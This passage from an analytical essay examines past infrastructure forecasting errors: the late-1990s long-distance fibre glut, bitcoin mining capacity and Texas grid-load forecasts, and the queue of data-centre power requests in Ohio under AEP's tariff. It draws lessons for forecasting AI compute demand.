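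### Measuring what carriers would not publish

Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate the real growth rate from partial data. At the end of 1997, the five largest public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. The two researchers guessed that half of all backbone traffic never left its own carrier's network and that two fifths of the rest crossed at private connections. That left about 30 per cent for the public points, which implied a total of 4,000 terabytes a month. They based a second estimate on MCI, another large carrier, which said it carried about 740 terabytes a month. MCI probably had between a fifth and three tenths of the market, which implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes.

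They also checked the figure by estimating how much data users received. About 20 million households had Internet accounts, each connected for some 25 hours a month and receiving about 5,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a month in total. They expected at least as much again from offices. All three methods are imprecise, but each gives a total of a few thousand terabytes. Public exchange traffic had been 500 terabytes in mid-1996, so traffic had roughly doubled each year since then.

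Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year (3.65 doublings) and about 25,000-fold in four years (14.6 doublings), compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles annually. The table starts both growth rates from about 3,000 terabytes in December 1997 and compares what the 100-day claim implied with Odlyzko's later estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

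| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 38,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 470,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 75 million |

Simple arithmetic was enough to show that Internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months, as claimed. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, started with the traffic of late 1994 and projected it forward at that rate to the end of 2000. Each of America's 150 million Internet users would by then have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could manage at most 28,000 bits a second.

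Other estimates of the true growth rate varied. RHK, a consulting firm, thought traffic was tripling each year. Larry Roberts estimated that it was growing fourfold a year in the first half of 2001, but Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers and a WorldCom executive, thought growth had probably been 80 to 100 per cent a year (Caslon). CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, noted in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of yearly doubling could therefore be too low, but even Roberts's fourfold rate, sustained for four years, would have multiplied traffic by only 256.

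### Most of the network was not the Internet

The Internet was a small user of long-distance fibre in 1997. Telephone calls and private lines, the circuits that companies lease to connect their own offices, took up far more of the bandwidth and grew more slowly. Applying the Internet's growth to all of it was a separate mistake, and would have been one even with the right growth rate. Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 give this, with total bandwidth set at 100:

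| Use | Bandwidth, 1997 | Annual growth | Bandwidth after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand for bandwidth grew about fourfold in four years. A planner who assumed that traffic on the whole network doubled every year would have expected sixteenfold growth, and one who assumed that it doubled every 100 days would have expected about 25,000-fold growth.

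Odlyzko says demand actually grew fourfold from 1997 to 2001, but he seems to have no separate measurement of it, so his figure may agree with the table only because both come from the same calculation. The 40 per cent rate is also uncertain. In 1998 he and Coffman estimated that private lines were growing at 15 to 20 per cent a year, but their paper listed the newer shared data networks separately and estimated that those were doubling every year. Together, these figures give total growth of about 3.7-fold. Changing the Internet's growth rate makes more difference. If Internet traffic had quadrupled every year, as Roberts thought it was doing by 2001, the total would have grown 28-fold.

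Traffic, measured in bytes carried rather than bandwidth bought, grew even less. The two researchers estimated that all American long-distance traffic was 46,000 to 50,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 82,000 to 102,000 three years later. Data customers bought fast lines so that files would arrive quickly, but the lines were idle most of the time. In 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko thought that private lines ran at 3 to 5 per cent of capacity, compared with about 33 per cent for telephone links.

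Some investors argued that new capacity would create its own demand. JANET, the network that serves British universities, provided a small natural experiment when it doubled its link to the United States on 28 May 1998. Its managers announced that afternoon use had soon passed 80 million bits a second out of a possible 90. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily records that traffic had risen by less than a third, while the share of the link in use on working days had fallen from nearly 60 per cent to around 35. The Swiss academic network tripled its transatlantic link that December. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko found a brief, small spurt in its traffic and then a return to the usual growth, which averaged 88 per cent a year over almost five years.

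### Better equipment on the same glass

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the total length of long-distance fibre strands in the United States grew about fivefold, slightly more than the fourfold rise in demand. Over the same years, engineers also raised the capacity of a single strand about a hundredfold. Together, these changes raised the network's potential capacity to around 500 times its 1997 level, so potential supply grew about 125 times as much as demand.

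The gain per strand came from sending several colours of laser light through it at once, each carrying its own data. In 1998 John Patrick, writing about the fibre company Qwest, described eight colours carrying 10 billion bits a second each. By 2002 a strand could carry 80 such colours, or 800 billion bits a second. The busiest American Internet route, from New York to Washington, had a capacity of about 140 billion bits a second. All American backbone traffic averaged about 300 billion, so one strand could in principle have carried all of it.

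Better lasers deepened the glut because they let a carrier raise capacity without digging. It only had to replace the equipment at the ends of a strand and at points along it. Older carriers could therefore expand almost as easily as the new companies that had just spent billions on trenches. If all the fibre of 1997 could have taken the new equipment, it would have carried a hundred times as much as before, and on average the country would have needed no new long-distance fibre. A carrier with exclusive access to the better lasers would have profited from them, but every carrier could buy them, so they pushed down the price of capacity. Newer AI chips likewise get more computing out of the same power connection.

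The 500 is a ceiling, because carriers bought lasers only for the strands they wanted to use. Dreazen cites a TeleGeography estimate that 2.7 per cent of installed fibre was in use in 2002, and Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share at 5 per cent worldwide in June 2001. These numbers make the waste look worse than it was, because digging costs far more than glass and it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. Qwest's conduit along railway tracks held 48 strands for itself and 48 for other carriers. Odlyzko saw a huge excess of long-distance fibre but a smaller one of lasers and routers.

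### What the insiders knew

In 2010 Odlyzko asked the network engineers' mailing list what its members had thought of the 100-day claim at the time. A reply by Jeffrey Young (2010), in *off-topic*, contains Odlyzko's summary of the answers. People who had joined the industry late or worked for small Internet providers tended to believe the claim. One remembered traffic growing a thousandfold in two years and had little reason to think that other companies were different.

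Engineers at the large carriers knew by the late 1990s that UUNET's claim about traffic growth was false. They couldn't see inside UUNET's network, but they could watch the traffic it exchanged with them, and they heard from salespeople which customers had moved and from suppliers how much equipment had been delivered. They told Odlyzko that they used to roll their eyes at the claim, though not in public. Some felt it would be disloyal to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Senior managers at Genuity, a mid-sized carrier, decided to keep quiet because admitting to slower growth might make the company look as if it was losing customers. Other engineers found the claim useful when they asked their own bosses for money.

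At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's Internet service were telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko, who also worked at AT&T, persuaded them that it was doubling each year. AT&T's own Internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, though the managers had thought it was shrinking. Many of them seemed disappointed. Odlyzko thinks they had believed in the tenfold growth, and that appearing to lose market share had helped them get a bigger budget.

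Genuity's silence resembles the reputational herding of Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers hide what they know so as not to stand out. An information cascade fits less well, because the best-informed people had not been swayed by what others did. Their knowledge never reached investors, although Coffman and Odlyzko reported in October 1998, before the companies had done most of the building, that traffic was doubling each year. Their report should have broken a cascade. Events in 1997 may have helped the false figure survive. Some engineers said traffic had slowed that year partly because equipment makers and local telephone companies couldn't keep up. Carriers therefore added capacity quickly in 1997 and 1998, they said, and to outsiders the Internet seemed to be exploding again.

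The evidence that people copied the forecast is much better than the evidence that they copied one another's networks. Companies that had all read the same wrong forecast could have overbuilt without looking at their rivals. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) blames easy money and deregulation as well as ambitious forecasts. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004), the economist Christiaan Hogendorn questions whether too many companies built networks. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on each other's routes, so two of them could count the same miles. Hogendorn separated the miles that each carrier owned from the miles it shared, and concluded that entry had been excessive only in swaps and leases. His finding is compatible with Odlyzko's, because Hogendorn counted miles of route and Odlyzko counted miles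 of strand, and a company can lay too many strands along a route that was worth building. But it does weaken the idea that a dozen companies rushed to build the same routes.

Competition neglect is easier to see. In his argument to analysts, Crowe compared the country's total fibre with its total traffic, but the traffic figure was wrong and the capacity of each strand was rising. A carrier that had considered how much capacity its rivals could add with new lasers would have expected prices to collapse.

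### The crash

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 per cent in each of the two years before Dreazen wrote, so a line that had cost $100 cost about $12. Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing, 360networks, XO and WorldCom, which had also misstated its accounts by more than $7.4 billion. Level 3 survived, but its shares had lost more than 95 per cent of their value. The fibre remained in place after the bankruptcies, and carriers that had shed their debts could charge less than those that had stayed solvent.

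Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, puts investment in the boom at $150 billion, about 1.5 per cent of a year's American output, and counts the roughly $100 billion of it spent on long-distance fibre as wasted. Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, found that carriers spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than traffic growth justified (Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*). Both figures are rough, but they are similar in size. Total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising after the crash, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, and the collapse was among equipment suppliers.

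Not everybody accepted that there was a glut. In February 2002, *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported that some analysts thought most routes between big cities were filling up rapidly and that the shortage was in connections to homes and offices. Three months later, *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reported that manufacturers and their trade association were predicting a shortage of fibre. The manufacturers had an interest in predicting a shortage because they had fibre to sell. The analysts had a better point, because a household with a slow modem could not use a fast backbone, however cheap it became.

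Owners did not publish how many strands they had lit, so we can only estimate roughly when the fibre came into use. In 2001 there was 125 times as much potential capacity per unit of demand as in 1997. If the three uses in the bandwidth table had kept growing at the same rates, and nobody had laid another strand, demand would have caught up in about eight years, or around 2010. At 40 per cent a year, the rate to which Cerf thought Internet growth might fall in 2003, it would have taken 14 years. Some years after the crash, in comments on Telecom Ramblings' *Optical Delusions and Illusions*, the fibre executive Dan Caruso defended a new round of construction as a real recovery. Much of that construction connected mobile-phone towers, schools and data centres, so it is weak evidence that the old routes between cities had filled.

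### Which forecasts failed

The claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days overstated traffic at the end of 2001 by a factor of more than a thousand. Few business plans can have relied on the 25,000-fold growth it implied, so the share of investment spent on unneeded capacity is a fairer measure of the error. On Odlyzko's figures, that share was about two thirds.

Companies built the long-distance fibre they had planned, with hardly any delivery error. A forecaster who had looked only at those plans would still have put potential capacity about a hundred times too low, because the plans left out the gain from better equipment. But the *Seattle Times* reported that many companies ran out of money before they could make the local connections to customers, who were often only yards away.

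Those who expected construction to continue were also wrong. In May 2000 O'Dell told his Stanford audience to plan for a network a million to ten million times larger within five years. Even the lower figure required growth of nearly 16 times a year, and UUNET had been growing about sevenfold a year. By June 2001 investment in fibre networks had dropped sharply, and the next year Dreazen thought it virtually impossible for a new fibre company to raise money. WorldCom was bankrupt by then. Even so, Odlyzko estimated that traffic doubled again in 2002.

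## Cryptocurrency mining, 2017 to 2025

Unlike railway and fibre companies, which had to guess how much customers would buy, bitcoin miners know decades ahead how many new coins the whole industry will earn, because bitcoin's software sets the number. They don't know what the coins will be worth, and their demand for chips and electricity follows the price. Forecasters who ignored this link to the price made large errors in predicting both.

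### How mining works

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts, so anyone may add a block of recent payments to the public record after finding a number that makes the block pass a mathematical test. The only way to find one is to guess, so miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second. The first to succeed earns a set number of new coins, plus fees from users. About every two weeks the software adjusts the test's difficulty so that the network finds one block every ten minutes, however many machines are running. The number of new coins started at 50 a block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years.

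Adding machines therefore doesn't add coins. If miners together earn $10 million a day and then double the number of machines, they still earn $10 million, and each machine earns half as much. In mid-2017, according to *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018), the best machine cost $2,400 and made 14 trillion guesses a second, while the whole network made about 10 million trillion. On its own, such a machine would have found a block about once every 14 years, so miners pool their machines and share the rewards.

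When the price of bitcoin falls, miners' options for reselling their machines depend on the type of chip. Early miners used graphics chips, which they could resell to gamers. Since 2013 most bitcoin miners have used chips that can only mine bitcoin. They can resell these only to other miners, who face the same low price.

### Predicting capacity from the price

Prat and Walter's model assumes free entry, which means that anyone can buy a machine and start. Miners buy when they expect a machine to earn back its price and its electricity. This puts a ceiling on what a unit of computing power can earn, because newcomers arrive whenever earnings reach the ceiling, and they dilute everyone's share. The ceiling falls over time as machines get cheaper. The rule for each day is:

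computing power = the larger of yesterday's computing power and (total reward ÷ ceiling)

Suppose the ceiling is 10 cents a day for each unit of computing power, and the total reward is $1 million a day. Miners will run 10 million units. If the price of bitcoin doubles, they buy machines until they run 20 million units. If the price then halves, each unit earns 5 cents. Miners stop buying machines, but in the model they never switch one off, so computing power stays at 20 million units until the price recovers or cheaper machines bring the ceiling down to 5 cents. At the rate of progress that the two economists estimated for 2014 to 2017, the ceiling would take about 11 months to fall that far.

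Only two of the model's numbers were fitted to the data, the starting ceiling and the speed at which it fell. Starting from the first day of each period and using only the value of the reward as input, the model closely tracked the network's actual computing power over the 608 days to January 2013 and the 913 days to March 2017. When fitted only to the early part of the later period, it still predicted the rest well.

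This does not count as successful forecasting, for two reasons. First, Prat and Walter left out the 20 months between the two periods, when specialised chips arrived and machines improved much faster than usual. A forecaster in 2013 could not have left those months out. Second, the model takes the price as given, and the price was very hard to predict. On their estimates for 2014 to 2017, the dollar value of the reward had about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.6 and 2.5 times its starting value a year later. Allowing for cheaper machines, a reward at the bottom of that range would support about 1.2 times the starting computing power, and one at the top about 5.4 times. Even with a nearly perfect model of miners, a forecaster would have had a fourfold range for the following year.

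Capacity also arrives late. When the price jumped by 30 per cent or more in a day, miners couldn't get machines as fast as the model predicted. *Economics of Mining Bitcoin* (Ghebali, Muntha and Wu, 2019) estimated that computing power followed the price with a lag of about 200 days. Bitcoin peaked at nearly $20,000 in December 2017, so by that estimate the machines ordered in response joined the network around July 2018, when the price was well under half as high. The student paper also calculated that mining as a whole had lost money since mid-2018, even if a machine lasts two years. Shipowners who order at the top of the market also lose money, but the fall in price could have caused miners' losses even if they had taken their competitors' orders into account.

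### How capacity disappears

Prat and Walter's model cannot produce a fall in computing power, but large falls occurred in late 2018 and in 2021. *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) adds an exit rule, under which miners retire machines for good once the revenue they expect is less than the running costs they would save.

The fall in 2021 happened because China's government began to shut down bitcoin mining that May. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China had hosted nearly half of the world's bitcoin computing power that spring. By early July, the network had lost about half of its computing power. The software then made the test easier, so each remaining machine earned about twice as many coins. This gave miners elsewhere a strong reason to expand, and the network had recovered by the end of the year. Many Chinese companies moved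 to the United States, where officials have identified 137 mining sites in 21 states (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

Mining sites are cheap and quick to build, and miners can run machines anywhere with power and an Internet connection. A forecast of the world's mining capacity would therefore have been wrong for about six months, while a forecast for China or Texas would have been wrong for years. AI companies cannot move as easily, because their buildings cost far more and governments restrict where they can send the best chips.

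### Nvidia's customers

Miners of some other cryptocurrencies, especially ether, kept using graphics chips. Nvidia designed these chips for video games, and their successors now train AI models. To forecast demand for the graphics chips, investors needed to know how many buyers were miners.

In May 2022 the American financial regulator, the SEC (2022), announced a settlement with Nvidia over its disclosures about cryptocurrency mining. In two quarterly reports for its fiscal year 2018, which ended in January 2018, Nvidia had described strong growth in its gaming business without disclosing that miners were behind a significant part of it. The reports mentioned mining in discussing other products, which gave the impression that gaming didn't depend on it. According to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*, senior managers had said internally that they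 wanted to capture the mining demand while sheltering the gaming business. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Nvidia's own forecasts were also poor. In the quarter to April 2018 it sold $289 million of chips specifically for mining. It expected to sell about $100 million in the next quarter but sold $18 million. In August it told investors to expect nothing more from mining that year, although it had expected a meaningful contribution. By November shops and distributors had too many mid-range gaming cards left over from the mining boom. Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the quarter to January 2019 but took in $2.2 billion, a shortfall it blamed partly on weak demand in China.

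Nvidia missed its forecast again in 2022. In May it forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter to July, but it took in $6.7 billion. Gaming revenue fell by a third from a year earlier, and Nvidia recorded charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from lower demand from miners, because the pandemic boom in video games was also ending and Nvidia said it could not measure with any precision how much mining had added to gaming sales. That September, Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a method that needs hardly any computing, which immediately removed the main reason to mine with graphics chips.

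Resale makes this kind of demand error worse for a chipmaker. When mining becomes unprofitable, the chipmaker loses the miners' orders and must also compete with their second-hand cards. AI chips have many more uses than mining chips, but if a company that rents them out fails, it could also flood the market with used ones.

### What Texas expected

Texas attracted miners with cheap power and light regulation. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, both estimated how much power the miners would need. The association's president, Lee Bratcher, gave reporters a figure in 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. Bloomberg's *Crypto Miners’ Electricity Use in Texas Would Equal Another Houston* reported ERCOT's first official estimate in April 2022. *LFL Definition & Bitcoin Mining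 Coming to Texas* (Bratcher, 2022) gave a new estimate from the association that September.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Extra mining load | Expected by | Total this implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Bratcher | 3–5 GW | 2023 | 3.5–6 GW |
| April 2022 | ERCOT | 5–6 GW | mid-2023 | about 6–8 GW |
| September 2022 | Bratcher | 2–3 GW | end of 2023 | 3.5–5 GW |

*ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that ERCOT observed 3.7 gigawatts of mining load in February 2025. Miners used between 0.7 and 2 gigawatts in 2021 and 2022, so they had added at most 3 gigawatts in nearly three years, about half of what ERCOT had expected them to add within 15 months.

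Requests to connect to the grid were much further from the outcome. By April 2022, miners had asked about connecting 17 gigawatts, and ERCOT was preparing for 25 gigawatts of mining over the next decade. The large-load queue, which included other industries as well as mining, grew from 17.4 gigawatts in April to 37.3 in October, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status* (2022). Staff had found and removed one duplicate project in the previous month. In another presentation, ERCOT acknowledged that it could not tell real projects from frivolous or duplicate requests, and that developers often requested an amount of power only to test what a site could get.

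Bratcher's September presentation shows how an outsider could have checked the queue. Bratcher dismissed a figure of 33 gigawatts as impossible because the world's bitcoin network used only 13 to 25 gigawatts. A mine cost $1 million to $4 million a megawatt, so 33 gigawatts would have cost $33 billion to $132 billion when money was tight. There weren't enough mining machines or transformers for much more than 3 gigawatts in the next 18 to 24 months. The association probably had an interest in reassuring officials who were considering new rules for miners, but its arithmetic was sound. Its forecast was the closest of the three, though miners took at least a year longer than it expected.

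*Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports ERCOT's later finding that new large loads of all kinds due between 2022 and 2024 had started about 220 days late on average. Developers were still requesting connections in October 2025, when the queue stood at 205 gigawatts. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that mining accounted for about a tenth of the queue, or some 20 gigawatts. That was more than five times what miners were using.

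The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) based its forecast on approved capacity rather than on developers' requests. *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (2024) reported that ERCOT had approved 5.5 gigawatts for large flexible customers, most of them miners. These customers had typically used about 65 per cent of their approved capacity, or some 3.6 gigawatts, which is close to what ERCOT observed a few months later. Developers wanted to have 26.5 gigawatts running by the end of 2025, but the EIA assumed that approvals would reach only 9.5 gigawatts by then. It forecast that large flexible customers would use 54 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025.

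That was still probably too high, partly because the agency got 54 billion kilowatt-hours by assuming that 9.5 gigawatts would run at 65 per cent all year, although it did not expect ERCOT to have approved that much until December. If approvals had risen evenly from the 6.5 gigawatts that the agency expected at the start of the year, the same method would give about 46 billion. Approvals also fell behind. S&P Global (2025) reported that 4.6 gigawatts of large loads were running at the end of July 2025 and that ERCOT had approved another 2.1. To reach 9.5 by December, ERCOT would have had to approve 2.8 gigawatts in five months, after approving about 1.2 in the previous eleven.

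Later in 2025, the EIA cut its forecast of 2026 US electricity generation by 55 billion kilowatt-hours from one month to the next. Utility Dive (2025) attributed the cut mainly to ERCOT, where data centres by then made up the larger part of the expected growth.

Forecasters also have to consider when miners use power. Miners can stop their machines in moments, and Texas bases part of a large customer's grid charges on its use at the summer peaks. In ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), miners and similar customers cut their use to half at the hours of highest summer demand, and to 15 per cent when demand is highest relative to wind and solar output. These cuts reduce 3.7 gigawatts of mining to 1.9 and about 0.6 gigawatts respectively. The state therefore needs far fewer power stations for miners than the size of their grid connections suggests.

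### Bitcoin and two degrees of warming

In 2018 Camilo Mora and colleagues at the University of Hawaii projected that bitcoin alone could push global warming above 2°C within three decades. They multiplied the estimated emissions per bitcoin payment in 2017 by a projected number of payments, which assumed that people would adopt bitcoin for everyday payments about as fast as they had adopted earlier technologies such as credit cards.

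But miners' electricity use barely depends on the number of payments. A block with 2,000 payments takes no more guessing than an empty one. In replies published in the same journal in 2019, Eric Masanet and colleagues objected that the projected growth was implausible and that the estimate for 2017 included old machines that would have cost more to run than they earned. Nicolas Houy argued that rational miners would not mine at a loss, so their revenue limits their emissions.

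To calculate Houy's limit, suppose miners pay 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Using 2,500 billion kilowatt-hours a year, somewhat under a tenth of the world's electricity, would cost them $125 billion. Since 2024 they have earned about 164,000 new coins a year, so, leaving fees aside, bitcoin would have to sell for about $760,000 to cover the power bill alone, with nothing left for machines. The required price doubles every four years because the number of new coins halves.

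Models that let miners buy machines but not retire them also exaggerate electricity use. Dai and colleagues point out that electricity use can never fall in such a model, so it can grow without limit relative to revenue. In their own model it stays within a range. Better machines also slow its growth, because each new generation makes more guesses per unit of electricity.

Even bitcoin's current electricity use was uncertain. Dai and colleagues compared their model with a Cambridge University index of that use, which many officials relied on. In August 2023 the Cambridge researchers lowered their estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 billion kilowatt-hours, and for 2022 from 105 to 95.5 billion. They had assumed that miners used every profitable model of machine from the previous five years in equal numbers, but delivery data showed that miners had favoured the newer, more efficient ones. The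 14 per cent revision for 2021 is small compared with the error in the 2°C projection, but it corrected an estimate of past use rather than a forecast.

*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (EIA, 2024), which drew partly on the Cambridge index, estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of American electricity. The EIA had started an emergency survey of miners to narrow this range, but dropped it after Bratcher's association and a mining company, Riot Platforms, sued. As with Internet traffic in the 1990s, the companies with the best data kept it private.

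### From mining to AI

Some miners began to repurpose unused or unprofitable capacity for AI. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, signed contracts in 2024 to house AI chips for CoreWeave, a cloud company that had begun by mining ether. Riot had built 400 megawatts of mining capacity in Corsicana, Texas, and planned to expand the site to a gigawatt. In January 2025 it halted the expansion and began to look for AI customers.

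AI companies want mining sites for their land, transformers and, above all, grid connections. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI data centre can be ready in 12 to 24 months, while new power stations and transmission lines often take three to seven years. Mining machines are useless for AI, and adding the better cooling and backup power that AI needs costs several times as much per megawatt as building a mine. A mining company's power supply is therefore more useful for forecasting AI capacity than its buildings or chips. But a forecaster who adds planned mining load to planned AI load may count the same grid connection twice.

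Converting mining sites to AI also removes the miners' flexibility. Miners stop when power is expensive because they lose little by stopping. AI companies have more to lose because their chips are much more expensive and their customers are waiting for answers. If AI companies took over all 3.7 gigawatts of mining in Texas and ran their machines constantly, demand during the grid's tightest hours would rise by about 3 gigawatts, even with no new grid connections.

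### Scoring the forecasts

Demand errors were worst for chips. Nvidia sold less than a fifth of the mining chips it had forecast three months earlier. The 2°C projection also began with a demand error. Mora and colleagues forecast the number of payments, but electricity use depended on the price of the coin.

In Texas, delivery was the larger problem. Developers delivered about half the load ERCOT had expected, in more than twice the time. Applications for power were an even worse guide to what would be built, since applying cost developers little.

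ERCOT's plan for 25 gigawatts of mining by 2032 looks like a continuation error, though miners still have time to reach that total. They would have to add about 3 gigawatts a year from 2025, roughly three times the fastest pace consistent with the figures since 2022. Bitcoin's price, which had encouraged the plans, fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later.

Herding among miners explains little of this. Prat and Walter reproduced the network's growth by assuming that miners responded to the price and did not copy each other. Investors who respond to the same price will act alike, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding. Dai and colleagues had to add "impetuous" miners to their model, which suggests that some miners entered when a patient investor would have stayed out, but not that they were following others. Herding may have mattered more among coin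 buyers. Prat and Walter suggest that news of early buyers' profits drew in more buyers and pushed the price up further, but they did not test this, and they left open whether bitcoin was a bubble.

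## Requests for electricity by data centres in Ohio and Texas

Large-load queues are useful to forecasters who measure AI compute in gigawatts, because data-centre developers must request power long before their chips arrive. But developers can request far more than they will use, as cryptocurrency miners did in Texas. Ohio's largest utility, AEP Ohio, found out how much power developers would commit to by charging for a place in its queue and then requiring 12-year contracts. Developers signed for less than a fifth of the power they had requested.

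### Joining a queue, or several

A developer asks the local utility for a connection, specifying its size, site and start date. The utility's engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what new equipment it would need, and then the utility offers a contract. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, uses two kinds, according to its summary of its 2024 forecast. A letter of agreement commits the customer to pay for connecting the site. An electric service agreement generally also commits the customer to pay for a minimum amount of electricity over several years, even if it uses less. A request may cost the developer very little until it signs one of these.

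Serious developers therefore apply in several places. Xie and colleagues call this rational risk management, because developers can't know in advance which utility will have power available, at what price, or whether local officials will grant permits. This becomes a problem when each utility treats the request as a separate project.

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre and has found sites in three utilities' territories. Each utility has an independent 40 per cent chance of supplying the power in time, so the developer has a 40 per cent chance of building with one application, 64 per cent with two and 78 per cent with three. A developer who applies to all three adds 1,500 megawatts to the queues but builds an average of 392. About three quarters of the requested capacity is never built, even though the developer intends to build and is not copying other investors.

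Small fees will not stop developers from submitting several applications. The third application raises the chance of building by 14 percentage points, so it is worth $72 million to a developer who would earn $500 million from the finished site. Xie and colleagues compare the problem with the queues of wind, solar and storage projects waiting to supply the grid. Developers of those projects also join several queues and have historically completed fewer than a quarter of the projects in them.

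### How AEP turned requests into a forecast

AEP sends a forecast of new loads each September to PJM, which operates the regional grid that includes Ohio. PJM uses these figures in its own forecast, which determines how much generating capacity it buys in advance. Ordinary customers may therefore pay now for capacity meant to serve data centres that are never built.

In 2024 AEP counted a project towards demand up to 2029 only if the customer had signed at least a letter of agreement and was negotiating an electric service agreement. These projects came to 8.1 gigawatts in the parts of AEP's territory on PJM's grid. For 2030 onwards it also counted some customers without contracts. AEP argued that it could not sign contracts without spare transmission lines and could not justify new lines without signed contracts.

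AEP Ohio's queue then stood at about 35 gigawatts. AEP counted only the customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and multiplied their requests by 60 per cent, the minimum share of contracted power for which its tariff then billed customers. The result was 6.7 gigawatts, about a fifth of the queue. Even so, AEP's total request to PJM more than doubled between 2029 and 2030, and PJM's staff asked it to spread the increase over three years.

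AEP also told PJM that the rest of the queue offered protection, because other customers could replace any who dropped out. This is true if customers drop out for unrelated reasons, but the queue offers much less protection if many of them depend on the same AI spending or if their requests duplicate projects in other states.

### The Ohio tariff

AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres in March 2023, saying that its transmission lines were full. In May 2024 it proposed a special tariff for them. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others offered a rival settlement, but in July 2025 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), adopted the one that AEP Ohio had reached with the regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate. PUCO also told AEP Ohio to end its moratorium on connecting data centres.

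The tariff covers data centres larger than 25 megawatts. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* sets out the main terms. Customers sign for 12 years, with a four-year ramp-up during which the minimum charge rises to 85 per cent of the contracted power. After that, a company that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85. Leaving early costs three years of payments. Customers without very strong credit must also put up collateral worth half their minimum charges.

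Developers had 45 days to request a study and pay a one-time, nonrefundable fee. AEP Ohio studied the sites that remained, told developers what service would cost, and asked them to sign. It reported the result to the regulator on 12 February 2026. The share of the queue that remained after this process depends on the queue's original size, which AEP Ohio usually gives as 30 gigawatts, though AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) put it at 38 gigawatts.

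| Stage | Power requested (GW) | Share of a 30 GW queue | Share of a 38 GW queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer paid for a study | 13.0 | 43% | 34% |
| Developer signed a contract | 5.6 | 19% | 15% |

Before the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio had signed contracts for another 12.2 gigawatts, which brings the total to 17.9. Those earlier contracts were not screened under the tariff, so they are excluded from the fall in the queue from 30 or 38 gigawatts to 5.6. AEP Ohio expects nearly 18 gigawatts of data centres to be running by 2035. In recent years, the peak demand of all its customers has been between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts.

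In September 2025, before the studies were finished, AEP had to give PJM a forecast of load from the queue. It multiplied the 13.0 gigawatts whose developers had paid the fee by the new 85 per cent minimum and forecast 11.1 gigawatts, beginning in 2031 and building up to 2035. Five months later developers had signed for 5.6 gigawatts, which the same method would convert to 4.8, less than half the forecast. AEP's estimate from a year earlier, based on which developers controlled their land, was closer to that figure, at 6.7 gigawatts.

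### Three explanations for the fall

AEP Ohio says that the tariff removed speculation. In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), the company's director of data-centre integration says that the rules distinguish real projects from "tire kickers". Accepting the fee and the contract does give some evidence that a project is real, since a developer with no customer or financing could hardly promise 12 years of payments. But a developer with a real project might also refuse those terms.

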